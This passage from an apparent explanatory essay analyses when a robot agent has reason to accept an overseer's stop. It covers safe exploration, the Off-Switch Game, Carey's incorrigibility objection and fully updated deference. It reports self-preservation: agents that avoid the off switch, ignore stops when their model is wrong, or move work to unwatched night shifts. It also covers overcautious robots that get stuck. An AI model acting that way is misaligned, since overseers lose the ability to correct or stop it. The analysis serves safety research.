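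### Two ways to get stuck

If repairs close corridor B, the surely allowed region shrinks to A, which doesn't lead to the storeroom. A robot that stays there will deliver nothing, even though six of the 12 regions permit the route through E. Chou and colleagues warn that the surely allowed region can be "tiny or disconnected". In their maze, it contained a path to the goal, but the path had nearly five times the cost of the adaptive planner's.

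With B open again, a cautious robot makes all its deliveries and the overseer never stops it, but the set of regions that fit never shrinks. The robot avoids the undetermined corridors because it knows nothing about them, so it never learns about them. Similarly, the Gaussian-process planner's cautious plans tend to stay near the demonstrations, where its uncertainty is already low, so data from those runs would add little. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that this caution may restrict the robot needlessly.

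An agent can sometimes learn about places it never visits. In another of the 2020 experiments, a collision at one point on the right of the map would have removed the doubt about the left side too, because the assumed formula for the obstacle's shape linked the two sides. But if the formula were wrong about the left side, the robot's actions on the right might not reveal the error.

### Getting unstuck

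A robot that compares only today's payoffs, and has nobody to ask, takes the detour whenever E is more than 13% likely to be forbidden. Looking ahead changes this. Suppose one trip through E would settle whether it is allowed, because the overseer stops every violation and nothing else. With $n$ trips to make, trying E gains $3n$ minutes if it is allowed and costs 20 if it is forbidden. It is worth trying on average if

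$$3n(1-p) > 20p.$$

Two trips are enough at $p = 0.2$, but it takes seven at $p = 0.5$ and more than 60 at $p = 0.9$. An agent that plans far enough ahead will therefore explore almost anything. But it gets the information by risking a violation, which many overseers would not accept however many trips lay ahead.

Asking is better if someone can answer. A one-minute question also settles the matter for all later trips, so it is better than trying E whenever $p$ is above 0.05, however many trips remain. But asking takes the overseer's time, and the answer may be wrong.

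A robot can also begin with a reversible step. In the maze, the quadrotor could approach a possibly blocked spot only if it could see the spot in time to brake without breaking any possible constraint. The parcel robot could drive up to the door of E and wait. A laser can't detect a rule the way it detects a wall, so waiting is informative only if the overseer tends to react early. If the overseer would stop the robot at the door half the time when E is forbidden, and never otherwise, waiting without being stopped lowers the probability that E is forbidden from 0.1 to about 0.05. Waiting takes time, and some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file, have no reversible first step.

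The last option is to state how much risk is tolerable. With the prior of 0.1, a tolerance of 10% per plan lets the robot enter E but not take the route through both E and F, which has a 19% chance of a violation. A robot that accepts a 10% risk in each of ten unrelated corridors has a 65% chance of breaking at least one rule, so designers should set the tolerance for the whole job, though setting it too low would leave the robot stuck again.

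### Does the agent have a reason to accept a stop?

An agent that explores will sometimes be wrong, and the overseer can help only if the agent accepts being stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would accept this. In the paper's model, a robot is trying to do what is best for a person but is unsure of $U$, the value of a planned act to that person. The robot can act at once, which yields $U$, switch itself off, which yields 0, or defer by announcing the act and letting the person decide whether to stop it.

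A perfectly rational person who knows $U$ allows the act only if $U$ is not negative, so deferring is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. Its advantage over the better of the other two options is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0) = \min\big(\mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)],\ \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\big).$$

The first quantity in the final bracket is the expected harm the person prevents, and the second is the expected benefit the robot would lose by switching itself off. Neither can be negative, and both are positive if the robot thinks the act could turn out either good or bad. Uncertainty therefore makes deferring valuable, for the same reason that free information never harms an ordinary Bayesian. If the person pressed the button at random, the press would carry no information and deferring would have no advantage.

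For the shortcut through E, the detour takes the place of switching off, and $U$ is 3 or −20. The advantage of deferring to a perfect overseer is the smaller of $20p$ and $3(1-p)$. At $p = 0.1$, this advantage is two minutes.

#### An overseer who makes mistakes

Suppose instead that the overseer wrongly blocks 10% of allowed acts and misses 5% of forbidden ones, and that deciding takes no time. If E is allowed, deferring yields $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$ minutes on average. If E is forbidden, it yields $0.05 \times (-20) = -1$ minute.

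| Action | Expected payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | $3 - 23p$ | 20 |
| Defer | $2.7 - 3.7p$ | 1 |
| Detour | 0 | 3 |

Acting alone has a higher expected value than deferring only if $p$ is below about 0.016, and the detour is best only if $p$ is above 0.73. Minimax regret also favours deferring. But if the overseer missed half of all violations, the largest regret from deferring would rise to 10, and the robot should take the detour. Being willing to accept a stop doesn't justify trying an action that the overseer may fail to stop.

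For a false-stop rate $\alpha$ and a miss rate $\beta$, deferring beats acting alone if $20(1-\beta)p > 3\alpha(1-p)$, and beats the detour if $3(1-\alpha)(1-p) > 20\beta p$. Some value of $p$ satisfies both inequalities exactly when $\alpha + \beta < 1$, which is the assumption that ruled out the contrary overseer. Without it, deferring is never better than both alternatives, so the robot has no reason to defer.

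Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general version for a robot whose belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows the act, $\pi'$ is its slope, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the person responds to the act's value. The second is what the robot would lose if the overruling were random. A robot that is certain of $U$ therefore has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake. The paper's example is that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

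The paper also models a person who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake. Under that model, someone who wrongly blocked 10% of acts worth three minutes would let through a 20-minute loss about once in 2.3 million times. But overseers who look away miss serious violations too, so it is safer to assume a fixed miss rate.

In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty made it defer more readily but also made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from, so designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible.

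#### Exceptions

The result depends on the agent valuing information. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that an agent may not value learning, or may not be certain that it will learn what people prefer. Lim's decision-maker, whose policy looked worse the more accurate the signal was, shows how an agent can fail to value learning under Γ-minimax.

Information that only the robot has can also weaken the case for deferring. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that the best strategy sometimes involves avoiding shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational, and that letting the person and robot exchange a limited amount of information can make the robot defer less. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent of this general kind shuts down when it should under four conditions. One is that the agent knows what the person has observed. Another is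 that the person never requests a shutdown when it isn't needed, which an overseer who makes false stops violates.

### An agent with the wrong model

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the off-switch result assumes the robot's model is correct, whereas people want an off switch mainly for when something has gone wrong. In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe act worth 1 and a risky act that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value the risky act has. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code and calculates the −50 as +54. It takes the risky act whatever the person says, because both values it considers possible are above 1. The person therefore loses 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. Since no game can earn more than 2, the person would be better off without the robot.

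Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it. If the robot is hard-coded to obey, the person can earn 0.9 on average by asking for the safe act and shutting down any robot that refuses. But the loss returns if the robot can avoid the states where the switch works.

Carey tried rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown. A large reward makes the working robots switch themselves off too. If the reward exactly equals what the robot expected to get by continuing, the robot is indifferent to shutdown once it reaches the switch, but it will avoid the switch for even a trivial gain.

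The robot in the corridors could easily develop a similar fault. Suppose that, in its model of the overseer, every stop on thick carpet is due to impatience. If the overseer stops it there because carpeted corridors are forbidden, the robot will treat the stop as a mistake, and further stops will only confirm its view that the overseer is impatient.

### When the agent has learned all it can

Another objection is that the robot's uncertainty won't last. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on AI alignment, describes an AI that considers several goals possible and believes that people know the right one. This AI has a reason to let people shut it down, but it may do better by avoiding shutdown, learning everything it can about the right goal, and then pursuing that goal itself. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown from the start. Hadfield-Menell and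 colleagues mention a similar limitation of their game, in which the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about $U$.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows the decline in obedience in a simpler setting, where a person gives orders and a robot learns from them what the person wants. If the person makes mistakes, a robot with a correct model gets more reward by sometimes disobeying. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best.

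That is a good outcome if the robot's conclusions are right. But if its model is wrong, as in Carey's objection, the robot will be confident, mistaken and unwilling to defer once it has learned all it can.

#### Does ambiguity keep the agent deferring?

A robot facing ambiguity that data cannot remove would never finish learning. Whether that answers this objection depends on what the overseer's decisions can reveal.

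The robot can't resolve its doubt about E by repeating the old routes, however many times it runs them, but it can by deferring to the overseer. Suppose the robot defers at the door and the overseer lets it through. With the error rates above and a prior of 0.1, the probability that E is forbidden falls to about 0.006. This is already below 0.016, so a robot that maximises expected value would defer once and then act alone.

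Deferring lasts longer if the overseer can see something about each run that the robot can't, such as whether the floor is wet. Suppose a shortcut with the same payoffs breaks the rule on 15% of runs. With unlimited data, the robot could learn that rate but not whether today's run would break the rule, so deferring remains the best choice every time. That changes if the robot gets a sensor that detects wet floors.

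Ambiguity that the overseer's decisions cannot reduce has the opposite effect. If the overseer blocks the robot with the same probability $b$ whether or not E is forbidden, deferring is worth $(1-b)(3-23p)$, which is never more than the better of acting alone and taking the detour. Arbital notes more generally that an AI averages over any uncertainty it cannot resolve and then behaves as if it had a single fixed goal. Minimax regret gives the robot no reason to defer either, because deferring to this overseer is equivalent to entering with probability $1-b$, which the robot could do by tossing its own weighted coin.

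None of this answers Carey's objection, because a wrong overseer model can produce an identified set that excludes the true region. Doubt about the regions inside the set won't help then. Considering more possibilities can help up to a point. Milli and colleagues found that a robot obeyed too little when its model left out something the person cared about, and obeyed more when its model included irrelevant features. But a robot that considered every overseer model possible would have to include the contrary overseer, and a stop would no longer be evidence of anything.

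#### Making obedience a separate requirement

Designers can instead require the robot to obey a stop regardless of what it believes. Carey proposes a shutdown module that is small and simple enough to verify and that works even if the robot's reward or prior is wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can satisfy a standard list of shutdown criteria across a broad class of problems. It therefore gives safety its own reward functions, which take strict priority over the task.

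Obeying every stop would delay the parcel robot only slightly, by an average of 0.3 minutes a trip if E is allowed and the overseer wrongly blocks one trip in ten. An overseer who stops the robot on every carpet would delay it far more. The requirement also has to cover the ways to avoid the switch that Carey describes, since a robot that obeys every stop could still move its deliveries to the night shift, when nobody is there to stop it.
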